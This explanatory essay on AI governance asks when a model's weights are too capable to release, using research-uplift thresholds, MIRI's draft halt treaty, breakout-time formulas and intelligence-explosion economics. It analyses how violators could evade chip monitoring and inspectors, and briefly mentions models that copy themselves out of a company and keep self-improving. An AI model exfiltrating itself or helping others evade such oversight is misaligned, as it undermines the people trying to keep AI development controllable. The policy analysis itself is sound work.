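# When an AI model should not be released: thresholds for AI research uplift and "Critical" capability

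## Why releasing a model can make AI development harder to stop

After training an AI model, a developer must decide who may use it and on what terms. The decision with the longest-lasting consequences is whether to publish the model's weights. These are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and the model uses to turn an input into an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

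*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey of the evidence, describes release as a scale. At the closed end, nobody outside the company has access to the model. With hosted access, the next step, the model runs on the developer's machines and customers send it requests through an app or a programming interface. Sometimes they may also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. With open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters, run them and modify them. Most such releases leave out the training code and data, so specialists call them "open-weight" and keep "open source" for the few that include everything.

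Developers keep more control over a model they host than over one whose weights they release. A host can monitor how people use the model, slow down or cut off an account, repair a safeguard, or withdraw the model altogether. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced systems, lists these controls and points out that none of them apply to a downloaded copy. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual wrongdoers, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can't reverse the decision. Theft has much the same effect, and "proliferation" refers to the spread of a model through either release or theft. As of December 2025,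 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights.

Any check on an open release therefore has to happen before the release. The usual check is a capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do. The developer or a government can decide in advance which result would require it to act, and that result is called a capability threshold. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) puts this commitment in if-then form. If a model has a certain ability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer waits until they are.

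A threshold can be based on a model's capabilities, its risk or the compute used to train it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compare the three in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models for stricter duties. Koessler and colleagues think risk is the right measure in principle but too hard to estimate for AI. They would use compute only as a first filter because it is easy to count but a poor guide to danger. They recommend that companies base decisions mainly on capabilities and use risk estimates to help set the capability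 thresholds.

### The question Barnett and Scher asked

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) lists about 400 research questions. Barnett and Scher work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has long worried about human extinction from AI. They expect AI that far surpasses human experts within years or decades. They think nobody knows how to give such a system reliable goals, and they conclude that the world should stop frontier development until somebody knows how. They call this a Halt, a worldwide moratorium that states enforce together, possibly for decades.

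Barnett and Scher concede that the political will for a Halt does not exist. Their main request is smaller: that governments build the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping, and decide later whether to use them. They call these means an Off Switch; a more neutral name is a shutdown regime. It would have to let some legitimate authority (they mention the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states) find dangerous AI projects anywhere, shut them down, and verify that no others are running. Stops could be shorter or longer, and could forbid a narrower or wider set of activities.

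An option of this kind can lapse before anyone uses it. So one of their questions is what level of proliferation would make an Off Switch infeasible, and beneath it they ask which capability evaluation should decide that a model must not spread. They give three examples, all in one line, and do not choose among them:

- a fivefold AI research uplift, meaning that the model multiplies by five what AI researchers and engineers get done;
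- the "Critical" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities;
- a direct test of whether the world could still put an Off Switch in place if the model were public.

The three tests differ in kind. The fivefold test is a measurement, at least in principle, although Barnett and Scher do not say what should go five times faster. "Critical" is a company's category that covers several kinds of danger, and their line does not specify which one. Elsewhere in the agenda they mention the Critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as an ability a government might want to keep to itself, but the level that fits the argument about stopping AI development is the one for models that speed up AI development. The direct test addresses what they want to protect, but no laboratory can run it, because the answer depends on chips,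 inspectors and treaties as well as on the model. It is probably best to treat the direct test as the goal and the other two as possible measurable substitutes.

### How a harmless model gets in the way

To halt frontier AI development, governments must be able to stop everyone capable of it. So far, few groups have been capable, because training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and few companies can make the chips. Skilled people are scarce too. Karnofsky estimated in late 2024 that the top teams had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each.

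A model that can do AI research eases the shortage of researchers. Karnofsky thinks that if a model could stand in for top researchers, running it at scale might be like hiring hundreds of thousands of them. A state-backed programme that was far behind could then steal the weights and quickly become competitive, or even pull ahead if it spent more money or took less care. Karnofsky was writing about theft, but publishing the weights would give every such programme the same opportunity without having to steal them.

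Unlike the familiar argument about dangerous models, Barnett and Scher's argument doesn't require the model to be able to hurt anyone. If a model can assist with AI research, its spread increases the number of actors who can work at the frontier, which makes a coordinated pause harder. Suppose, hypothetically, that eight organisations in two countries can build the most advanced systems. A pause requires two governments to agree and inspectors to monitor eight organisations. Then someone publishes a model good enough at research that sixty organisations in twenty countries can do the same work. None of them has done anything wrong, but a pause now requires twenty governments to agree, and it fails if one of the sixty organisations continues in secret.

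The release may also weaken the best tool for finding violators, which is tracking chips. Barnett and Scher would base enforcement largely on chips because large clusters are detectable and the supply chain is narrow. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), warns that AI able to automate much of AI development could speed up the discovery of more efficient algorithms, which could make up for restrictions on hardware. If a dangerous system needed only a tenth of the chips, inspectors would have to track clusters a tenth the size, and there are many more of those. A violator would also need less time to get from permitted models to a dangerous one, a period known as the breakout time.

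Releasing a model with open weights makes AI development harder to stop because downloaded copies keep working on private machines throughout a halt. Hosted access also speeds up research for paying customers, but an authority can order the host to switch the model off, which ends the help for all of them at once. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a worse case, in which models that are stolen, or that copy themselves out of a company, go on improving themselves or other systems after they have spread.

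This argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement. Barnett and Scher do not estimate how many capable actors a given release would add, and the number depends on what would-be developers are short of. If most are held back mainly by a lack of chips, a free supply of research skill changes little for them. Tse and colleagues argue that the danger of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. The same ought to hold for AI research, perhaps more strongly, since experiments also use chips. This reduces the worry but does not remove it, because well-resourced states and companies are the ones a halt has to bind, and a treaty can run into trouble long before there are thousands of capable developers.

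### The usual case against release is about misuse

Most of the debate over open weights concerns direct harm. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the standard argument that openness has served software well, but for some highly capable models the potential for misuse may be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a person who has the weights can train the refusals away. Karnofsky's proposed thresholds illustrate the harms people fear. One is a model that can coach someone with a college education, moderate funds and no relevant expertise through making a chemical or biological weapon. Another is a model that can raise a middling state's hacking operations to the level of the best intelligence services.

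The misuse case and the shutdown case call for different tests and remedies. The worrying recipient is malicious or reckless in the misuse case, but may be a respectable company or a university doing legal research in the shutdown case. Developers can also make a model less useful for weapons by filtering hazardous material out of its training data. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which filtered models resisted later tampering far better, without performing worse on unrelated tasks. It seems hard to do the same for AI research, because customers are paying for help with programming, debugging and running experiments. Society can also defend itself against some misuse by screening orders for synthetic DNA or patching software, but it has no similar defense against an increase in the number of competent AI developers.

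A model could therefore pass every weapons test and still fail Barnett and Scher's test, which concerns whether it helps people build better AI. Conversely, a specialised biology model might be dangerous if misused but useless for AI research.

Tse and colleagues, who work on open-weight risk, leave the second category, loss of control, out of the risks that open release makes worse. They come from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. Their framework covers misuse and accidents, but they find "no substantial evidence" that open release increases the risk of loss of control relative to proprietary release. They promise to add it if evidence appears, and the red lines they borrow from a companion framework do include it. Barnett and Scher have not supplied that evidence, but they describe how a release could add to the risk even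 if the released copy is no harder to control than a hosted one. In their account, the danger comes from the next model, which someone else builds, so an inventory of the harms that a particular release causes could easily miss it.

### The premise is contested

This argument matters only to people who want to keep a global halt possible, and many do not. Barnett and Scher list points on which readers may disagree with them: a long halt may be politically or technically impossible, aligning advanced AI (giving it the goals its makers intend) may be easier than they assume, and defensive technology may keep up with attackers. They say their plans would change if they were substantially wrong on these points. They also admit that an Off Switch could serve authoritarian ends. In their comparison of four futures, they rate its risk of locking in bad values as "Mid", the same as for today's light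 regulation.

MIRI's position has not changed since. Its April *Summary* (2026) restates the case for first building the means to halt AI development, then halting once the political will exists. But the draft treaty concedes that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to stop.

Much of the industry favours open release. On July 24, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*, it then had 25 signers, whose main request was that Washington avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signers by August 2, including OpenAI, which joined later. They argue that closed models are not inherently safe, since attackers can breach them and outsiders cannot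 see them fail. In the text Microsoft (2026) published, they also say that open weights can mitigate risk. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that penalising open models at home would give other countries the lead in them. The letter's point about closed models and Brookings' point about leadership do not answer the argument about halting, because they concern security and competition if development continues, as most of the signers plan for it to.

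Someone can also want governments to have the option of halting AI development and still deny that release decisions should protect that option. Withholding a model has immediate drawbacks for researchers, small companies and countries without a frontier developer of their own. It helps only if governments later decide on a halt and releasing the model would have prevented the halt from working. Someone who thinks a halt is unlikely, or who expects chip controls to be enough to enforce one regardless of which models are public, could reasonably conclude that the drawbacks outweigh the benefit. Barnett and Scher would answer that governments can lift a restriction at any time, but nobody can take back released weights.

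## Deriving the threshold from what a shutdown regime needs

The direct test on Barnett and Scher's list can also be used to check their fivefold figure. That limit is too strict if a halt could survive the spread of a model with a fivefold uplift, and too loose if a threefold uplift would already wreck the halt. It makes sense to work out what a halt requires and derive the number from that.

A model fails the direct test if releasing it would cause an otherwise workable halt to fail. Whether it would depends on how the halt is designed. Barnett and Scher left the detailed design of an Off Switch as an open question in May 2025. MIRI supplied a design six months later in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a commentary on each article.

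### Finding chips, detecting forbidden work, responding in time

Governments enforcing a halt would have to know where the AI chips are, detect forbidden work, and intervene before anyone finishes it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for locating chips and detecting forbidden work. Four of them set a limit on training, and MIRI's limit is the strictest.

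MIRI's proposed treaty would ban any new training run above 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. For models that existed before the treaty, the limit on further training would be 10^23 operations.

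These limits work only if inspectors know where the chips are. The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. MIRI puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the rule would spare nearly all households. Breaking the training limit while staying under the cluster limit would also take a long time, since 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations but two years to perform 10^24.

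The draft's timetable for finding existing clusters starts with the largest. For each cluster size, the table shows the draft's schedule, how long a cluster would need for a banned training run, assuming that its chips work at half their peak speed, and what Koopmanschap and Barten think an observer could see from outside.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 operations | Registered by | What gives the site away |
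|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Large water-cooling plant, 10 megawatts of power |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hotel or hospital |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Almost nothing: it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Even less |

The second and third columns nearly match, which means inspectors would reach each size of cluster at about the time its owner could complete a banned run. That schedule is tight, and the draft is not quite consistent about it. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, while the appendix allows two years for the smallest.

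The last column is the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could control known chips, since inspectors can cut the power to a monitored building as a last resort, and could track new ones, because a handful of companies make the essential parts. Hidden sites are harder to detect. They cite a program that identifies data centres in satellite images, which found all the sites in its sample above 10 megawatts but none below. A state that tries to hide its chips might conceal a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in the world, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They admit that their figure of 10,000 for reliable detection rests on a single analysis of public images, and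 that intelligence agencies may do better.

Limiting chips alone would not be enough, because better algorithms let the same chips do more. MIRI cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI considers this feasible because few people can do the research. It counts about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, and reports a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical.

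Under the draft treaty, a government must acknowledge another's concern within 36 hours, explain itself within five days, and admit inspectors within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection. If the activity continues, the others may impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the chips. But a challenge inspection requires consensus in the treaty's Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its spies and decide whether to act alone, which the draft permits on credible evidence. Between two nuclear powers, that decision could easily take months.

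### What a public model does to this design

The draft also covers models that are already public. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, many of them with open weights. The draft allows people to keep using these models, because MIRI sees no feasible way to stop them, but bans retraining them on a large scale. MIRI also thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through their use, which makes monitoring easier. Publishing a model that is capable enough would remove that advantage, so the model may fail the direct test, at least for this design.

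Inspectors would then have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. MIRI expects this to be more invasive, since it is easier to tell whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing forbidden research. If the model is public, controlling its use may be impossible. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, so a small group could run a very large research model on hardware that it never had to declare. The group would be short of computing power, though, because the model and its experiments would have to share the same 16 chips.

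The research ban would also be harder to enforce, because it depends on watching a fairly short list of people. If a public model can do much of what those people do, a government could staff a secret project with competent engineers who have never worked at a leading laboratory and are not on any list. With a smaller staff, the project would also have fewer potential whistleblowers, on whom the draft relies heavily to find hidden work.

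Detection also depends on the size of the site. Suppose building a dangerous system takes a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which satellites can usually find. If the computing needed falls by two-thirds each year, a cluster of 1,000 will be enough after about two years, and an observer would find it hard to tell from a hotel. If a public model made research on algorithms five times faster, the same drop would take about five months. A ban should slow such research, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave how much to future work.

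None of these effects has a natural cut-off. A slightly better model makes secret research slightly easier, and a halt can still work despite some secret research if inspectors catch it early enough. So the threshold has to come from comparing how long a violator needs with how long everyone else needs to find and stop the violator.

### Borrowing from the Iran deal

Arms control offers a precedent for setting limits by breakout time. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stocks to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. The permitted stock was not dangerous in itself, and negotiators chose the limits to give other governments about a year to respond if Iran broke them.

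A proposal published in September 2026, ahead of an expected summit between the American and Chinese presidents, applies this idea to AI. It would permit only models from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach danger. It defines danger as AI that can improve itself without human help or can help someone carry out an attack with biological weapons. The proposal rejects a freeze at today's frontier. It also rejects a line drawn just below the first dangerous model, because a harmless model that is 80 percent of the way to danger could let a rogue project cover the remaining 20 percent before anyone notices.

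The figure of two to three years allows for a large error. The proposal's author actually wants one year, so that slow institutions have time to react, and concedes that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If governments aim for three years and their estimate is three times too long, they still have one year, whereas the same mistake when aiming for one year would leave them four months.

The comparison with Iran fails in some respects, and most of the differences make AI harder to control. The most important is that AI speeds up its own development. Having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help a country enrich the other half, but getting halfway to a dangerous AI system may well help a developer go the rest of the way. (Enriching uranium doesn't take even effort either, since most of the work goes into the first few percent of enrichment, but enriched uranium doesn't make the centrifuges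 work faster.) An estimate of breakout time that assumes a steady pace will therefore be too long.

Iran also had no bomb when it signed, and inspectors mostly knew which sites to watch. By contrast, millions of AI chips are already in use around the world, and MIRI thinks smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone. Downloaded models would also be harder to collect than uranium, because an owner can keep a copy and give away a thousand more.

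AI is easier to control than uranium enrichment in one respect, because fewer companies supply the essential equipment. A country that wants centrifuge parts can usually choose among Western, Chinese and Russian suppliers. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all of those chips. Governments could stop new production by controlling a few factories, but they might still suspect each other of cheating, as they have under past arms agreements. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was honouring it. A long breakout time makes cheating less dangerous, because a rival who cheats gains little before the other side finds out.

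MIRI also considered breakout time, and accepted a shorter one than it could have had. If governments scrapped the existing chips and factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The draft leaves both in place, under monitoring, so that people can keep using current AI. Its effectiveness therefore depends more on what is public than a harsher treaty's would, because a violator can start with existing chips.

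### A formula for breakout time

A rough formula shows how a public model changes breakout time:

T = D / (c × m)

T is the breakout time in years. D is the gap between the best model a violator can get and a dangerous one, measured in years of progress at a leading laboratory without the model's help. The violator's own pace is c, as a fraction of that laboratory's. The progress multiplier m is how many times faster capabilities advance with the model's help. It is usually smaller than the speed-up on single research tasks, because some of the work, such as waiting for experiments, doesn't get faster.

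Suppose, using invented numbers, that danger is four years of normal progress away (D = 4) and that a secret project with few chips and few experts moves at a fifth of a leading laboratory's pace (c = 0.2). If public models don't help with research (m = 1), the project needs 4 / 0.2 = 20 years, and inspectors would have that long to find it. If a public model makes progress five times faster (m = 5), the project needs 4 / (0.2 × 5) = 4 years.

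Four years is still too long an estimate, because the project will use its own improved models along the way. Suppose that m rises evenly with the distance covered, from 5 at the start to 15 at the end. Each stretch then takes less time than the one before, and adding up the stretches gives

T = (D / c) × ln(15 / 5) / (15 − 5) = 20 × 1.10 / 10 ≈ 2.2 years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The released model is the same as before, and only the feedback has changed. It cuts the breakout time nearly in half.

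Governments can use the formula to set a threshold by choosing the breakout time they need and solving for the largest m they can allow in public. With D = 4, c = 0.2 and a multiplier that triples along the way, a two-year breakout time allows a starting value of about 5.5, and three years allows about 3.7. Barnett and Scher's figure of five would meet the lower end of the two-to-three-year target but not the upper end, so on these numbers it is at least in the right region. But their figure measures how much more researchers get done. A fivefold gain in that sense would probably mean a smaller m, and on these assumptions the halt might still provide enough breakout time.

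OpenAI's Critical level can substitute for the direct test on the same condition, which is that a model at that level gives a multiplier near the highest the halt can withstand. If the level is far above that maximum, a model could stay below Critical and still make a halt unworkable.

### Why the number of holders matters

The formula describes one violator, but an open release gives the model to everybody. Suppose each violator has a 2 percent chance of reaching a dangerous system before anyone stops it. With five violators, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10 percent. With 100, it is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. To bring the chance that at least one succeeds back to 10 percent, inspectors would have to cut each violator's chance to about 0.1 percent.

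Millions of people might download a model, but nearly all of them will have neither the chips nor the wish to break a treaty. The number that matters is how many actors would try. A release can raise that number by making an attempt look worthwhile to states and companies that had no chance before.

The calculation also assumes that the violators succeed or fail independently, but they probably wouldn't. If one trick for hiding chips from satellites works, it may work for everyone who learns of it. If inspectors catch one project, they may learn how to recognise the next. In the extreme case, where the violators either all succeed or all fail, 100 of them have the same 2 percent chance as one. The true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 87 percent, and more holders would still increase the risk in all but the extreme case.

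A shorter breakout time also raises each violator's chance of finishing before inspectors stop it. Suppose that inspectors have a 62 percent chance each year of finding and stopping a secret project, again an invented figure. About 2 percent of such projects would still be running after four years, and about 12 percent after 2.2 years. If five violators each have a 12 percent chance of success, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 10 percent if each has a 2 percent chance. A release can therefore increase the risk both by adding violators and by giving inspectors less time to catch each one.

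### How far to trust the numbers

D is the least known input, and everything else scales with it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in its conference version, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. Those are times to reach the existing frontier. MIRI calls the distance from there to superintelligence unclear and gives no estimate, but it cites experts whose median dates for AI that automates AI research run from 2028 to 2033. The September proposal predicts full self-improvement within one or two years at current rates. Those rates already include help from AI, so the distance in years of unaided progress would be longer.

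Proposed training limits differ widely. MIRI would ban runs above 10^24 operations, while two of the rival proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list would ban them only above 10^27. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed to a third each year, that thousandfold gap equals about six years of progress. Some of the gap must reflect politics, since a strict limit requires giving up more, but part of it reflects disagreement about where the danger begins.

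The next table shows how this changes the threshold, again assuming that c is 0.2 and that the multiplier triples on the way.

| Distance to danger (D) | Largest starting m for a 3-year breakout | Largest starting m for a 2-year breakout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 years | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 8 years | 7.3 | 11 |

A fivefold multiplier is comfortably safe in the bottom row and much too high in the top one, so anyone who proposes a fixed figure is also guessing at D. The formula may be better used to make that guess explicit. It also shows that the permitted multiplier should shrink as public models get closer to danger, because D shrinks. A model that was safe to release at one time might therefore not be safe two years later, even if its measured uplift were the same.

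The value of c is a little easier to influence, because governments can limit chips. In the formula, halving the violator's pace makes up for doubling the multiplier. The September proposal describes the same tradeoff, in which a pause that permits a stronger model and a given number of chips per owner may have the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and twice as many chips. Governments could therefore respond to an unwelcome release by lowering the limit on chips. They can lower it only so far, however. MIRI already expects trouble enforcing a limit of 16 H100s, and below that, inspectors would soon be dealing with ordinary computers.

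The formula also treats c and m as separate when they are connected. Running a research model and testing its ideas both take chips, so a project with very few chips would get less out of the model than a leading laboratory does. Its m would be lower and its breakout time longer than the formula suggests, which makes the formula too pessimistic about release. But the formula is too optimistic about governments' response, because it measures time from when the violator begins and leaves out how long they argue over the evidence.

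A discovery can also lower a threshold that governments have already set. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which was worth about two years of ordinary progress. If someone leaked an idea of that size during a halt, D and the breakout time in the example with m fixed at 5 would both fall from four years to two. Under the September proposal, the authority would respond by withdrawing the strongest permitted model and falling back on the one before it. It can do this when a few companies hold the weights and can delete them, but not when the model is already public. A threshold for open release therefore has to leave room for whatever people may discover or leak during the halt, which MIRI expects could last decades.

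## What a fivefold speed-up of AI research means

The fivefold uplift on Barnett and Scher's list could mean at least three things. It could be task speed-up, such as a researcher fixing a bug in one hour instead of ten. It could be an increase in output per researcher, which is how much more research one person finishes in a month, including the jobs the model doesn't help with. Or it could be the progress multiplier from the breakout formula, which is usually the smallest of the three.

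The progress multiplier is also the hardest to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the data for a model of how AI speeds up its own development. It found almost no evidence on how much research effort a more capable AI model adds, because studies of uplift do not relate productivity to gains in capability. For now, anyone who wants a progress multiplier has to infer it from task times or staff surveys.

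### From single tasks to a researcher's output

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week programming and the other half deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If a model makes the programming ten times faster, the same work takes 20 + 2 = 22 hours, so the researcher works 40 / 22 ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Even if the programming took no time, the researcher would only be twice as fast.

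If a model speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor of k, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − f + f/k). For a fivefold speed-up, f has to be at least 80 percent, even if the model does its share instantly. If the model works ten times as fast as a person, f has to be about 89 percent.

A genuine fivefold gain in output would therefore mean that the model had left people with at most a fifth of the work they used to do. That should worry a government whose halt depends on tracking a few thousand skilled people. However, the formula assumes that researchers keep the same mix of work. They will probably do more of whatever has become faster to do, such as running ten extra versions of an analysis, so the number of finished tasks will rise faster than the amount of useful research.

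*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways models improve. They can become cheaper, which supplies more AI labour for the tasks they can already do, or more capable, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the example above, making the model a hundred times cheaper would not raise the gain above two. Raising the automated share of the work from 80 to 90 percent, however, would raise the maximum gain from five to ten.

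### From output to progress

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a model that writes code quickly doesn't make the experiments run any faster. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that progress depends equally on labour and computing power:

progress = √(labour × computing power)

If computing power stays fixed, doubling the pace of progress takes four times the labour, and a fivefold progress multiplier takes 25 times. A fivefold gain in output per researcher is like having five times the labour, so it makes progress only 2.2 times faster. If a model sped up half of each researcher's tasks tenfold, each would work 1.8 times faster, and the lab would progress about 1.35 times faster.

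The equal weights are assumed for convenience. Under standard economic assumptions, an input's weight equals its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has a weight of one-third, doubling the pace takes eight times as much labour, and a fivefold speed-up takes 125 times as much.

Both versions may still be too generous, because they let extra labour make up for missing chips without limit. Epoch AI has compared AI research with American manufacturing, where workers and machines replace each other less easily. If AI research is similar, it argues, a speed-up from software alone would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that disputes this conclusion, sets out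 the argument with a more general formula:

progress = (½ × computing power^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the square root again. When ρ is below zero, progress has a ceiling, however much labour is added. The manufacturing estimate corresponds to ρ = −0.4, and economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15. The table shows the ceilings and the labour needed to reach two different multipliers, with computing power held fixed.

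| ρ | Highest possible multiplier | Labour needed for 2× | Labour needed for 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 4 times | 25 times |
| −0.2 | 32 | 4.5 times | 54 times |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 5.2 times | About 1,700 times |
| −0.5 | 4 | 5.8 times | Impossible |
| −1 | 2 | Impossible | Impossible |

Doubling the pace of research takes roughly the same amount of labour for every value of ρ except the one in the last row. Depending on ρ, a fivefold pace takes 25 times the labour, takes 1,700 times the labour, or is impossible. So a company that has measured a twofold speed-up has learned very little about whether a fivefold one is possible without more chips.

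Forethought thinks ρ for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0. Its best argument is that the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands. Those estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can also run more experiments. Finally, Forethought finds a ceiling below ten implausible, given everything that unlimited talent could do to improve experiments. This argument is weaker because the ceiling is what the two sides disagree about, and Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept a low one.

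Data from AI companies have not resolved whether labour can readily replace computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour can readily replace computing power in one of their two models, but not in the other, which assumes that the experiments that matter are those close to the size of the largest training runs.

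So a lot depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. But predicting how a known design will scale is easier than finding out whether a new one works at scale. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that cutting off computing power might even speed up work on algorithms, because people who are short of chips have more reason to use them efficiently.

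### Whether progress can feed on itself

Better models speed up AI research, which in turn produces better models. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether this loop could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips once AI does all the research. They call that outcome a software intelligence explosion.

In a simple illustration, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and the doubling after that comes sooner still. If it takes six papers, they need three months and progress slows. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

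Eth and Davidson express this condition with a number r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write the same condition as an equation for software quality A:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

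λ measures how much extra labour helps, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ / β. With their average values of 1.40 and 1.01, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace would be five times faster after about 15 months and ten times faster after about 17, provided that AI does all the research and nothing else gets in the way.

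Those values come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 article by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three fields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The ranges around two of these estimates extend below 1, one of them as low as 0.38. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published in each field, which leaves out ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. Computing power was also growing quickly in those years, so some of the gains may be due to chips rather than researchers. When Eth and Davidson allowed for fixed computing power, they lowered their own best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2, a range that fits either outcome.

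*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* has a similar problem, because whether progress accelerates in its model depends on a parameter that nobody can yet measure. The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also disagree most about this parameter with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to test the loop on current models. They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, which suggests that 1 percent more effort yields about 1 percent more efficiency. Gaining one point on the index takes about 15 percent more efficiency, so the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point adds at least 15 percent to research effort.

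They put the actual figure at about 9 percent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025. They think the fourfold productivity gain suggested by a survey of Anthropic's engineers is too high, and the loop would have needed a gain of more than ninefold over those 16 points to sustain itself. They say the figure is rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The calculation is rough, especially the part about research effort, because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their spending.

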